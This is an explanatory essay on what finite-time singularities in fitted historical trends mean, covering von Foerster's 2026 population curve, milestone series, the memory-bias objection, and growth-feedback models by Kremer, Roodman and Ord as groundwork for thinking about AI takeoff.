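# What a finite-time singularity in a historical trend means

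## Finite-time singularities and the dates read from historical curves

A function has a finite-time singularity if it goes to infinity at a finite date. For example, 1/(2027 − t) goes to infinity as the year t approaches 2027, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. Since 1960, researchers have fitted functions of this kind to historical data, most often world population, but also world output and lists of major events in the history of life and civilisation. Some of these functions fit the data very closely. When extended forward, the fitted curves go to infinity at definite dates, many of them between 2026 and 2060. Each curve's date is called its singularity date, written t*.

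Neither a population nor an economy can be infinite, so the curve must be wrong at t*. We therefore need to interpret the date before we can use it to draw conclusions about the future. The possible interpretations differ greatly, and choosing between them takes a little simple mathematics.

### Three laws of growth

Growth laws are easiest to tell apart by how the percentage growth rate depends on current size. Let N be the population and dN/dt the number of people it gains per year.

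Under exponential growth the percentage rate does not depend on size at all:

dN/dt = kN

Under exponential growth, a population grows at the same yearly rate k whether it has a million people or a billion. Its size after t years is N = N₀e^(kt), where N₀ is the starting population. It doubles about every 0.69/k years, or 69 years at 1 percent a year. The population can become enormous, but it is finite at every date, so exponential growth has no singularity. This is easy to miss because people use "exponential" loosely for anything that rises steeply.

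Under logistic growth the percentage rate falls as the population fills its environment:

dN/dt = kN(1 − N/M)

Here M is a ceiling. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling the curve reaches its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, and it then levels off. Biologists have good reason to use this law, since crowding usually makes life harder for each individual. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) point out in *Doomsday* that fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes fit it reasonably well, but they argue that humans are different.

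Under hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size:

dN/dt = N²/C

Dividing both sides by N shows that the rate is N/C, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The solution is

N = C/(t* − t)

and it has a singularity at t*. The constant C has the odd unit of person-years. It is the population multiplied by the number of years left until t*, a product that stays the same all along the curve.

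Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Not all super-exponential growth reaches infinity. If a quantity's percentage growth rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every year, regardless of its size, the quantity will eventually overtake any exponential but remain finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity because the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity's size. If dN/dt is proportional to N raised to any fixed power above 1, even 1.1, N reaches infinity in a finite time.

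Take a hyperbolic curve with C = 180 billion person-years and t* = 2027, which is close to what von Foerster and his co-authors found. In 1827, with 200 years to go, the curve gives 180/200 = 0.9 billion people. It gives 1.8 billion in 1927, 3.6 billion in 1977 and 7.2 billion in 2002. The doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, and the next would take 12.5. The infinite series of these intervals adds up to 200 years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times between 1827 and 2027, which is all the singularity means mathematically.

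| Year | Years left to 2027 | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1693 | 334 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1827 | 200 | 0.9 | about 1.1 |
| 1927 | 100 | 1.8 | about 2.0 |
| 1977 | 50 | 3.6 | about 4.2 |
| 2002 | 25 | 7.2 | about 6.3 |
| 2023 | 4 | 45 | 8.06 |

The actual figures for 1693 and 2023 come from Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), and the rest are rounded from standard historical and United Nations estimates. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, yet for three centuries it is never off by much more than a fifth, but by 2023 it is off by a factor of more than five. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still slightly ahead of the 1960 curve in 1994. It dropped behind soon afterwards.

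### How a population curve yields a date

Nobody can see where a steep curve goes vertical by looking at it. The trick is to plot 1/N instead of N. Turning the hyperbolic solution upside down gives

1/N = (t* − t)/C

which is a straight line sloping down to zero, and it reaches zero at t*. In the worked example, 1/N is 1.11 in 1827 and 0.56 in 1927 (with N in billions). It lost half its value in a century, so on a straight line another century uses up the rest, and the date is 2027. A ruler is enough.

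The same plot distinguishes the three laws. Exponential growth gives a 1/N curve that flattens as it falls and never reaches zero, while logistic growth gives one that settles at 1/M, well above zero. The plot gives a singularity date only if the points lie on a straight line or bend down more steeply than one. Physicists routinely use such plots for quantities that diverge at a phase transition, but Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, knew of no demographic paper that included one for population. The line he fitted to data from 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030.

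With real data, the singularity date depends on which points are used. A straight line through the reciprocals of the actual populations for 1827 and 1927 in the table reaches zero around 2050, while a line through those for 1927 and 1977 reaches zero around 2022. A proper fit uses many points rather than two, but the exercise gives a fair idea of how far a singularity date can move when population estimates are uncertain by a few percent. Estimates for the early nineteenth century are at least that uncertain.

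The most famous of these dates is older than the 1/N plot. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and in 1960 he was working at the University of Illinois. With Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot he collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copied from one another. Their hypothesis was that people, unlike fruit flies, can communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population might be better at dealing with nature and grow faster as a result. They let the percentage growth rate rise with a power of N, left that power open, and had the data decide. By least squares (the standard method of choosing the curve that minimises the squared errors) they obtained

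N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from this curve by about 7 percent. An exponent of exactly 1 would make the formula the pure hyperbola of the worked example, and 1 is just about at the edge of the fitted exponent's margin of error, ±0.009. The fit is in effect a measurement of hyperbolic growth, since the procedure did not force the exponent to be close to 1.

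The decimal date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth. The stated uncertainty was 5.5 years in each direction, so the choice of a specific day, especially a Friday the thirteenth, is plainly a joke. The paper contains other jokes. Von Foerster and his coauthors predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death." They also ran the formula backwards to find when the population was one, a hypothetical Adam, and got 200 billion years ago, several times the age of the universe even by the estimates of the time.

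It is less clear how much of the rest was a joke. *Time* magazine reported soon after publication that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and wanted a striking way to show where unchecked growth leads, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. Yet when mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", the authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The paper's subtitle makes the infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and its last pages propose preventing that outcome by cutting the birth rate to about half.

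Later work undermines von Foerster and colleagues' claim that Charlemagne, given their formula and the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The claim suggests that the date is fixed and that each generation can estimate it more precisely. Yakovenko's fit to the record from 10,000 BCE up to 1700 puts the singularity in the year 3130. Part of the difference comes from his formula, which adds an exponential term that dominates in early periods, and part presumably comes from better data. Still, he finds that growth sped up about fourfold around 1700, and no one could have inferred that from the earlier data.

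Extrapolation can also produce dates that are too early. Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, notes in an essay quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) that someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Anyone given a singularity date should ask which period of history was used to calculate it.

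The exponent gives a more technical reason for caution. Von Foerster's group plotted the logarithm of N against the logarithm of the years remaining. The slope of such a plot gives the exponent, but drawing the horizontal axis requires assuming t*, and a slightly different slope can compensate for a wrong t*. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who put the singularity at 2052, tried three preset dates on data up to 2000. Yakovenko reports that they found exponents of 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. All three are near 1, so a modest change in the exponent moves the date by twenty years, and a singularity date reported without its exponent is an incomplete result.

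### How a list of milestones yields a date

A milestone series is a dated list of major events in cosmic, biological and human history, used to measure the pace of change. It contains no growing quantity like a population, so the analyst has to construct one. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, charted several such lists in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, with the time to the next event on the vertical axis, so the line falls towards zero. By then, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had already inverted this measure. He divided one year by the gap to the next event, which gives a rate in events per year that climbs towards infinity as the gaps shrink towards zero.

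In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) applied Panov's step to the list of milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts. Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva, compiled the list. Kurzweil's version has 27 entries, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the human genome. Modis places the industrial revolution 225 years before 2000 and his next milestone, which combines modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aeroplanes, 100 years before 2000. The gap is 125 years, so the rate at the industrial revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 events per year. Modis dates the first multicellular life to a billion years ago, and the next milestone comes 570 million years later, so the rate there is one event in 570 million years.

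Korotayev then looked for the singularity date that let a power law pass closest to all these rates. The answer was 2029, and the formula is

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

where y is the number of events per year. For the industrial revolution it gives almost exactly the 0.008 of the list. The exponent is again so near 1 that the law is a simple hyperbola. An exponential curve, by contrast, fits the same points very badly: it accounts for 28 percent of the variation, where the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 percent. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential throughout his book, and on Korotayev's showing he had drawn a hyperbola without noticing.

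If the rate is 2 divided by the time remaining, each gap between milestones is about half of the time remaining, so each milestone falls roughly midway between the previous one and t*. Each doubling of the population curve likewise halves the time remaining until its own date.

Panov's own list, which he compiled independently of Modis, gives nearly the same result. It has 20 "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life, and Korotayev's fit to it is

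y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

The two compilers used no sources in common, and their entries barely correspond between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev, a historian and social scientist in Moscow, writes that he doubted such lists until he saw this agreement, which he takes as evidence of a real regularity in the planet's history. He was further impressed that the exponent and date matched those in the 1960 population formula, though he concedes that such close agreement between the dates involves a good deal of coincidence.

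The agreement in exponent is more interesting than the date, which rests on much less evidence than one would expect from the 99.9 percent figure. The Modis list begins ten billion years ago, and moving the singularity from 2029 to 2129 makes almost no difference to the fit that far back. Even for the invention of agriculture, 11,000 years ago, a shift of a century changes the time from then to the singularity by less than 1 percent. Only the last few milestones, from the past few hundred years, can narrow down the date.

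The date of the singularity depends heavily on the period of history it is calculated from. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, another of Korotayev's presentations, includes a formula of Panov's which assumes that the time remaining shrinks by the same factor from each milestone to the next. That formula puts the singularity in 2004 when applied to the whole history of life, and in 2064 when applied only to human history from the Middle Palaeolithic onwards.

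### Four readings of a singularity date

A singularity date is calculated from a real pattern, but it has a wide margin of error. People have interpreted such dates in four ways.

- The date is the limit of the model: by then the fitted law must have stopped describing the world, and the curve carries no information about what replaces it.
- The date is the approximate time of a crisis or a regime change, a switch of the system to behaviour governed by a different law.
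- The date belongs to a slowdown, so that the acceleration gives way to something like the upper half of a logistic curve, with the inflection point somewhere near t* (Korotayev's own view).
- The date is the start of a new mode of evolution, in which something other than human beings, machine intelligence being the usual candidate, carries the acceleration further.

Two checks should come before any of these readings. The first is what the diverging quantity measures, because an infinity can result from the choice of measure and disappear under a different one. The second is whether any feedback process could make the quantity grow as fast as the fitted law requires, since a good fit without a mechanism is a weak reason to expect the next point to fall on the curve. The readings can then be tested against the evidence one at a time, from the weakest claim, the limit of the model, to the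 strongest, the new mode of evolution. Only after that can we work out what they imply for AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and the speed at which it does so.

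## Checking what the diverging quantity measures

An infinity in a formula can come from the way we measure something. For example, someone who walks at a steady pace past the North Pole, a few metres to one side of it, crosses a hundred degrees of longitude in seconds. The closer the path runs to the pole, the faster the longitude changes, without limit. This happens because the lines of longitude all meet at the pole, and on a map with a different grid the walker's coordinates would change at an ordinary rate.

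Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity. The best-known example is in Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916. His formula for distances near a mass contains the factor 1/(1 − r_s/r), where r measures the distance from the centre and r_s depends only on the mass (about 3 kilometres for the mass of the Sun). The factor is infinite at r = r_s, which is the event horizon, the surface from inside which light cannot escape. By a distant observer's clock, a falling object never reaches the horizon, but by its own clock it crosses in a finite time. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that physicists needed decades to establish that the infinity at the horizon was an artefact of the coordinates. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre, where the curvature of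 space and time diverges.

### Reliability that reaches 100 percent

Ord gives an example from engineering, the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this measure becomes infinite.

Suppose a machine gets 90 percent of its tasks right in 2020 and gains one percentage point a year. Its failure rate is then (2030 − t)/100, and the average number of tasks between failures is the reciprocal, 100/(2030 − t). That is 10 tasks in 2020, 20 in 2025, 100 in 2029 and infinity in 2030. An analyst who saw only these figures would have a perfect hyperbola with a singularity date of 2030, while the underlying progress was a straight line. In 2030 the machine reaches 100 percent on this kind of task, and nothing else happens. It may still be hopeless at harder tasks. (Ord notes that the METR time horizon, a widely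 used measure of AI capability, behaves somewhat like this.)

He also calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so taking logarithms makes a singularity harder to see but does not remove it. The population curve in the worked example, 180 billion/(2027 − t), has a base-10 logarithm of 11.3 one year before the singularity and 18.8 one second before it. The logarithm grows very slowly, but it still reaches infinity in 2027.

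Taking logarithms changes the type of growth when there is no singularity. Ord gives the example of the Elo rating in chess, which is the logarithm of a player's strength as measured by the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means their odds of winning have improved roughly exponentially. So whether growth is exponential can depend on the scale, but if one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other.

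The agreement ends when one of the measures has an upper limit. Reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, so the infinite range of the time between failures fits into a finite interval. But we can rescale any quantity to fit a finite interval. If we score a population of N billion as N/(N + 10), then 10 billion people score one half and an infinite population scores 1. The graph now reaches 1 in 2027 instead of going to infinity, but a score of 1 still means infinitely many people. A bounded scale shows that an infinity is harmless only if its end point is a state the world could be in. The world could contain a machine that makes no mistakes on some set of tasks, but not an infinite population.

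Population passes this check easily because it is a count of people, and no sensible change of units removes the infinity. Milestone series are much harder to check.

### What an infinite rate of events would mean

In a milestone series, the diverging quantity is the number of events per year. The last entry in Modis's list dates from 1995. Applied from that date, Korotayev's formula requires further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and infinitely many more before 2029.

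The meaning of an infinite rate of milestones depends on what counts as a milestone. If each one must be as large as agriculture or the printing press, an infinite rate is as impossible as an infinite population. If milestones have no fixed size, the rate can rise simply because smaller events are counted closer to the present.

Modis (2025) reports in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* that he gathered 128 milestones from the domestication of fire onwards, using Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar, a Nobel laureate's list, a list he had drawn up with a colleague and one from ChatGPT. He sorted them into time bins that widen geometrically into the past. He treated each cluster of entries as a single "canonical" milestone, dated by their weighted average. One of the 14 canonical milestones combines 19 entries, including the First World War, and is dated to 104 years before 2000.

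The longer list that Korotayev fitted also consists mostly of averages. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis warns that this makes the dates of some events, such as the asteroid collision, look slightly off. One entry covers the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which span about 200 million years. Another covers nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik, which all happened within a few decades.

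Bins that widen geometrically limit how many clusters can appear in each tenfold stretch of time. The same number of bins covers the period from 10 million to 1 million years ago as covers the period from 100 to 10 years ago. The procedure therefore favours clusters that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, though it doesn't force them to be. The list has about three entries for every tenfold step towards the present.

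Modis also needs the events to be equally important. He defines an event's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next event, so for equally important events the added complexity is one divided by that time. He doesn't measure complexity separately, so inserting another event soon after an existing one automatically increases the complexity attributed to the existing one.

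### The recall objection

People remember recent events better than distant ones and list them more densely. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), after compiling his own list of milestones. He found that the intervals between major developments of the past 40,000 years keep halving and converge around 2040. He advised readers to treat the list with caution because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see that date.

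He imagines historians in 1525 doing the same exercise. Western book printing arrived around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would converge on 1540. He suggests that both individuals and societies give the same amount of memory to stretches of time that get exponentially longer the further back they are. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much room in history books as the period from four to eight.

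Suppose the compiler of such a list picks events from 10, 20, 40, 80 years ago and so on, each twice as far back as the next most recent. These events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of "years ago".

| Years before compilation | Date, if compiled in 1900 | Date, if compiled in 2000 | Gap to next event (years) | Events per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,280 | 620 | 720 | 640 | 0.0016 |
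| 640 | 1260 | 1360 | 320 | 0.0031 |
| 320 | 1580 | 1680 | 160 | 0.0063 |
| 160 | 1740 | 1840 | 80 | 0.0125 |
| 80 | 1820 | 1920 | 40 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 1860 | 1960 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 1880 | 1980 | 10 | 0.1 |

An event that happened a years ago is followed by one a/2 years ago, so the gap is a/2 and the rate is 2/a. For the list made in 1900, a is 1900 − t, which gives

y = 2/(1900 − t)

This is an exact hyperbola with an exponent of 1 and a singularity in 1900. The list made in 2000 gives 2/(2000 − t). Spacing the events by a different constant factor changes the numerator, but the exponent is still 1 and the singularity still falls on the day of compilation. Korotayev's formulas for the two real lists have the same form, with an exponent close to 1 and a numerator close to 2.

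Their excellent fit doesn't count against this explanation. The rates in the Modis list span about eight powers of ten, so even if the points typically missed the curve by a factor of two, it would still account for about 98 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale.

If memory alone explained the trend, we would expect fitted dates of about 2000, because both lists were compiled within a few years of then. The fitted dates are 2029 and 2027. This discrepancy is weaker evidence against the memory explanation than it seems, because only the last few milestones fix the date. Adding twice the gap after a milestone to the milestone's own date gives a rough singularity date for that milestone alone. The result is 2025 for the industrial revolution, 2000 for the cluster around 1900 and 2040 for the one around 1950. A compiler who is a little reluctant to call very recent events historic will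 leave a long final gap, which moves the fitted date a few decades past the year of compilation.

Such decisions are hard to avoid. Modis recalls someone telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. Including it would have kept the list close to the dates that fit the hyperbola. He left it out, and his next milestone is AI, which he dates to 2023.

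### Two replies

Modis replies that the very greatest milestones should survive in memory, and that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anything of that rank to have been forgotten. This addresses forgetting, but the objection is equally about listing too many recent events. Schmidhuber's historians of 1525, who had forgotten nothing recent, counted recent events that hardly anyone would count now.

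Korotayev approaches the problem through the Weber–Fechner law from the psychology of perception, which holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so equal ratios feel like equal steps. Applied to time, the distance between 10 and 20 years ago feels like the distance between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago, which is the spacing in the table. In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?* (2020), Korotayev accepts that this effect can produce a hyperbolic series but concludes that real acceleration is the main explanation for the Modis and Panov lists. Harper finds the case convincing in *Fresh Look at the Global History* (2020), a review of the book that includes Korotayev's chapter. He also reports that another contributor, Graeme Snooks, thinks the true long-run trend is exponential.

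Korotayev's other papers give two reasons for trusting the pattern. One is that Modis and Panov compiled their lists independently. Korotayev (2018) documents in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* that Modis relied on Western publications in English and Panov mostly on Russian ones. This rules out copying, but the two men could still have shared a point of view. Both were looking back from about 2000, and if people remember the past on a logarithmic scale, both would get a hyperbola ending soon after 2000 whatever books they read. The two lists also agree much better on the formula than on the events, which weakens Korotayev's argument because logarithmic recall would produce the same result.

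His better argument is the population curve, since the size of past populations doesn't depend on what people remember. Korotayev (2022) calls it "by no means an accident" that the milestone rate and world population follow the same law. But population data can support only a small part of the milestone curve. Yakovenko finds that population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually sped up, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Of the 27 milestones, 23 are older than that. Korotayev can cite earlier work that traces hyperbolic population growth back one million or even four million years, but even this would leave the first eleven milestones without support, because they predate humans.

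So the reply shows that acceleration in recent centuries is real, but not that events sped up hyperbolically over four billion years. The recall objection is compatible with the recent acceleration.

### Refitting with older events

The natural test is to drop the recent entries, refit the curve and see whether the date changes. No such refit appears to have been published for either list. The closest is Modis's remark that dropping several of the *early* milestones would hardly change his fit.

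A rough version is possible with the dates he published. Fitting a simple hyperbola to only the gaps that closed before 1500 gives a singularity around 2075, with a standard error of more than 250 years. The estimate is so imprecise because the dates implied by single milestones vary widely. Agriculture gives about 3190, the first writing 2033, classical Greece 1557 and the fall of Rome 2362. The older events are as compatible with 1900, 2000 or 2300 as they are with 2029.

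If we delete the last few rows of the table above, the remaining rows still point to the year of compilation, because the same person chose them in that year. A stable date would therefore show that the last few entries are not responsible for it, but even a precise date couldn't rule out recall. For that we would need lists written in earlier centuries, containing what people at the time thought important. A list from 1900 should point to somewhere near 2029 if the acceleration is real, but to somewhere near 1900 if recall produces it.

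The closest thing to such a list is a 1909 attempt by the American historian Henry Adams to calculate a singularity from human history. Korotayev reports that one version of the calculation gave 1921 and the other 2025, so each side can cite one of the dates. He also mentions that Sergey Grinchenko, using a different method in 2001, got 1981. There are too few cases, and their methods differ too much, to decide the question. Until someone runs the test on a proper collection of old lists, a milestone date near 2027 should not count as independent confirmation of the population date.

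## Checking whether a feedback process could produce the divergence

World population passes the first check because changing units doesn't remove the infinity in its trend. The second check is whether a feedback process could make the population double infinitely many more times before t*. Only certain kinds of feedback can do this.

### The blow-up condition

Let A be any growing quantity, and suppose its speed of growth depends only on its current size:

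dA/dt = f(A)

To find how long A takes to reach infinity, divide the climb into small steps of height dA. At size A the quantity moves at speed f(A), so the step takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up all the steps from the starting size A₀ gives the total:

t* − t₀ = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at a definite date if this integral converges to a finite number, and never does if it diverges. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The condition also requires f(A) to stay positive as A grows, because growth stops at any size where f(A) is zero, such as the ceiling of a logistic curve.

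For the hyperbolic law f(N) = N²/C, the integral is C/N₀. With C = 180 billion person-years and 0.9 billion people in 1827, this is 200 years, which again puts the divergence in 2027. For the exponential law f(N) = kN, the integral is a logarithm that rises without limit, so it gives no finite date for a divergence.

If the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^B for some positive B, each doubling of A takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. For the hyperbola, B is 1 and the factor is one half. When B is only 0.1, the factor is 0.93 and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first, which is still a finite time.

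The percentage growth rate can also rise with size without producing a singularity. The standard example is

dA/dt = kA log A

Here the percentage growth rate is k log A (a natural logarithm), which rises without limit as A grows. The growth is therefore super-exponential, but the integral of 1/(A log A) diverges, so A is finite at every date. Starting from A = 2 with k at 1 percent a year, successive doublings take 69, 41, 29 and 22 years. These times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit. The solution is a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A is 10 today, it is 100 after 69 years, 10,000 after 139 and 100 million after 208.

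Ord suggests that this law could arise if A counts researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their total number, because they learn a little from one another. He also reports that Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the word "singularity", argued for the same law in 2003 and thought infinite knowledge implausible in a finite world.

### More people, more ideas, more people

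The historical case for hyperbolic population growth needs a reason why a larger population would grow faster in percentage terms. Von Foerster's group suggested cooperation as the reason. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer supplied an explicit mechanism by combining two assumptions that were both fairly old by then.

The first is that technology limits population, as Thomas Malthus had argued. Output is

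Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

where A is the level of technology, p is population, T is the fixed amount of land and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the last, and income per person falls as people crowd onto it. Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles at the size that the technology can just support, and that size is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). An invention such as the plough makes people better off for a while and more numerous in the end.

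The second assumption is that more people have more ideas. One person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so an invention costs the same whether a thousand or a billion people benefit. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

(dA/dt)/A = gp

where g is research productivity per person. Since population follows technology, its own growth rate is a fixed multiple of this:

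(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic law, with the constant C equal to (1−α)/g. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years. If the law is right, the growth rate divided by the population should be constant, at 0.56 percent a year per billion people for C = 180 billion person-years.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth rate (% a year) | Growth rate per billion people |
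| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

The first three columns come from Kremer's data, and the last is the third divided by population in billions. Between the first row and 1960, population rises about 24,000-fold and the growth rate about 6,800-fold, which is an impressive match for a law with one constant. The choice of rows makes the match look somewhat better than it is. The last column would be 6.7 for 5000 BC, and zero or negative for the centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. The early estimates are also very rough. The figures are steady only from about 1700, which is also when hyperbolic growth began, according to Yakovenko.

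Kremer's second piece of evidence doesn't depend on fitting a curve through time. Among societies without technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations later had faster growth in both technology and population. If growth had accelerated simply because time passed, there would be no reason to expect the larger societies to grow faster.

One objection is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones argued that technology's growth rate shouldn't rise in proportion to population, since productivity growth didn't speed up after the Second World War. Kremer takes the fairly extreme case in which each invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, and so a shrinking percentage. With a land share of about one third, the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(2/3). The exponent is smaller but still positive, so in this case the blow-up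 condition still holds and the singularity comes later.

Breaking the link from ideas back to people removes the divergence. In Jones's version with population growing at a steady percentage rate, technology also settles into steady exponential growth. With a constant population, technology's growth rate falls. In Kremer's simplest model the link cannot break, because people always turn extra output into extra children. His more general version allows for the recent levelling off of growth rates. In that version, population adjusts slowly, income rises, and people who are rich enough have fewer children, so the feedback that produced the hyperbolic growth can also end it.

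### Roodman's model of world output

The most careful attempt to turn this kind of feedback into a forecast is David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, used data on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His data go back to 1,000,000 BCE, but his preferred estimate starts at 10,000 BCE.

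Earlier authors had fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as measurement error. In a feedback process this is wrong, because a shock alters everything that follows. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays whatever depends on the wheel. Roodman therefore made random shocks part of the process. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

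where y is world output, s sets the scale, B measures how strongly growth depends on size, and δ covers growth or decay that doesn't depend on size. Shocks arrive continuously and their effects accumulate, so the equation gives a probability distribution over possible histories. The actual record is one draw from it. Models of this type are common in finance, where they describe asset prices and interest rates.

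He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions from the previous observation. The model's median date for the explosion, starting from 2019 output, is 2047.

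A model with random shocks can include histories that never explode, but in Roodman's fit their probability is about 10⁻⁶⁹. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, restates the forecast as an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and growth in recent decades gives some reason to doubt it. Without δ and the shocks, the time left until the explosion is 1/(B × the current growth rate). For the explosion to come in 2047, 28 years after 2019, output would have to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, which is the rate the long-run fit implies for an economy of that size. Output had actually doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7 percent a year. At that rate, the formula gives a date near 2069.

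Roodman doesn't believe in the infinity either. He writes that the outcome "seems crazy" and conflicts with the laws of physics. He presents the model as an outside view, an estimate based on the historical record as a whole, to compare with the usual inside view that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less. His main argument is that steady growth appears in standard growth models only because economists assume it, by having technology or population grow at a fixed rate set outside the model. If all the inputs to production can grow through reinvestment, steady growth almost never occurs, because it requires the feedback to have exactly the right strength. Acceleration is therefore easier to explain than the roughly constant growth of American income per person since 1820.

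His colleague disagrees about how puzzling the recent record is. In the most plausible models of innovation, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Under these models, we shouldn't expect growth to accelerate after about 1880, when extra output no longer reliably produced extra people. They do give super-exponential growth if extra output increases the population. The two therefore largely agree that acceleration depends on whether extra output produces new minds. Whether AI could restore that link is a central question for forecasts of AI takeoff.

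Roodman offers two possible meanings for the infinity. Output might rise enormously without becoming infinite, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse because growth destroys something it depends on. In another version of the paper's abstract, he notes that the infinities disappear if natural resources also respond to economic activity, and that an explosion can then turn into an implosion. Both outcomes involve instability, which is the conclusion he draws from the fit.

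### Why the length of each round matters

All the equations so far assume that any increase in A immediately contributes to further growth. Real feedback takes time. In Kremer's account, somebody has an idea, harvests improve, more children survive, and those children grow up and have ideas. Ord calls the time for one complete loop the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

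A feedback loop that runs in rounds of fixed length can't reach infinity in finite time, even if the continuous version does. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A². The integral of 1/A² from 1 to infinity is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose the growth happens in rounds, each lasting one unit of time and adding A² to A. After the first round, A is 2. It then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is again roughly a double exponential, but A is finite at any date because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount. The same is true of any other rule that adds a finite amount per round.

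To reach infinity by a finite date, a process of this kind has to fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time. If the nth round takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ, Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity exactly when

- the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The rounds must shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to infinity, even though they also keep getting shorter.

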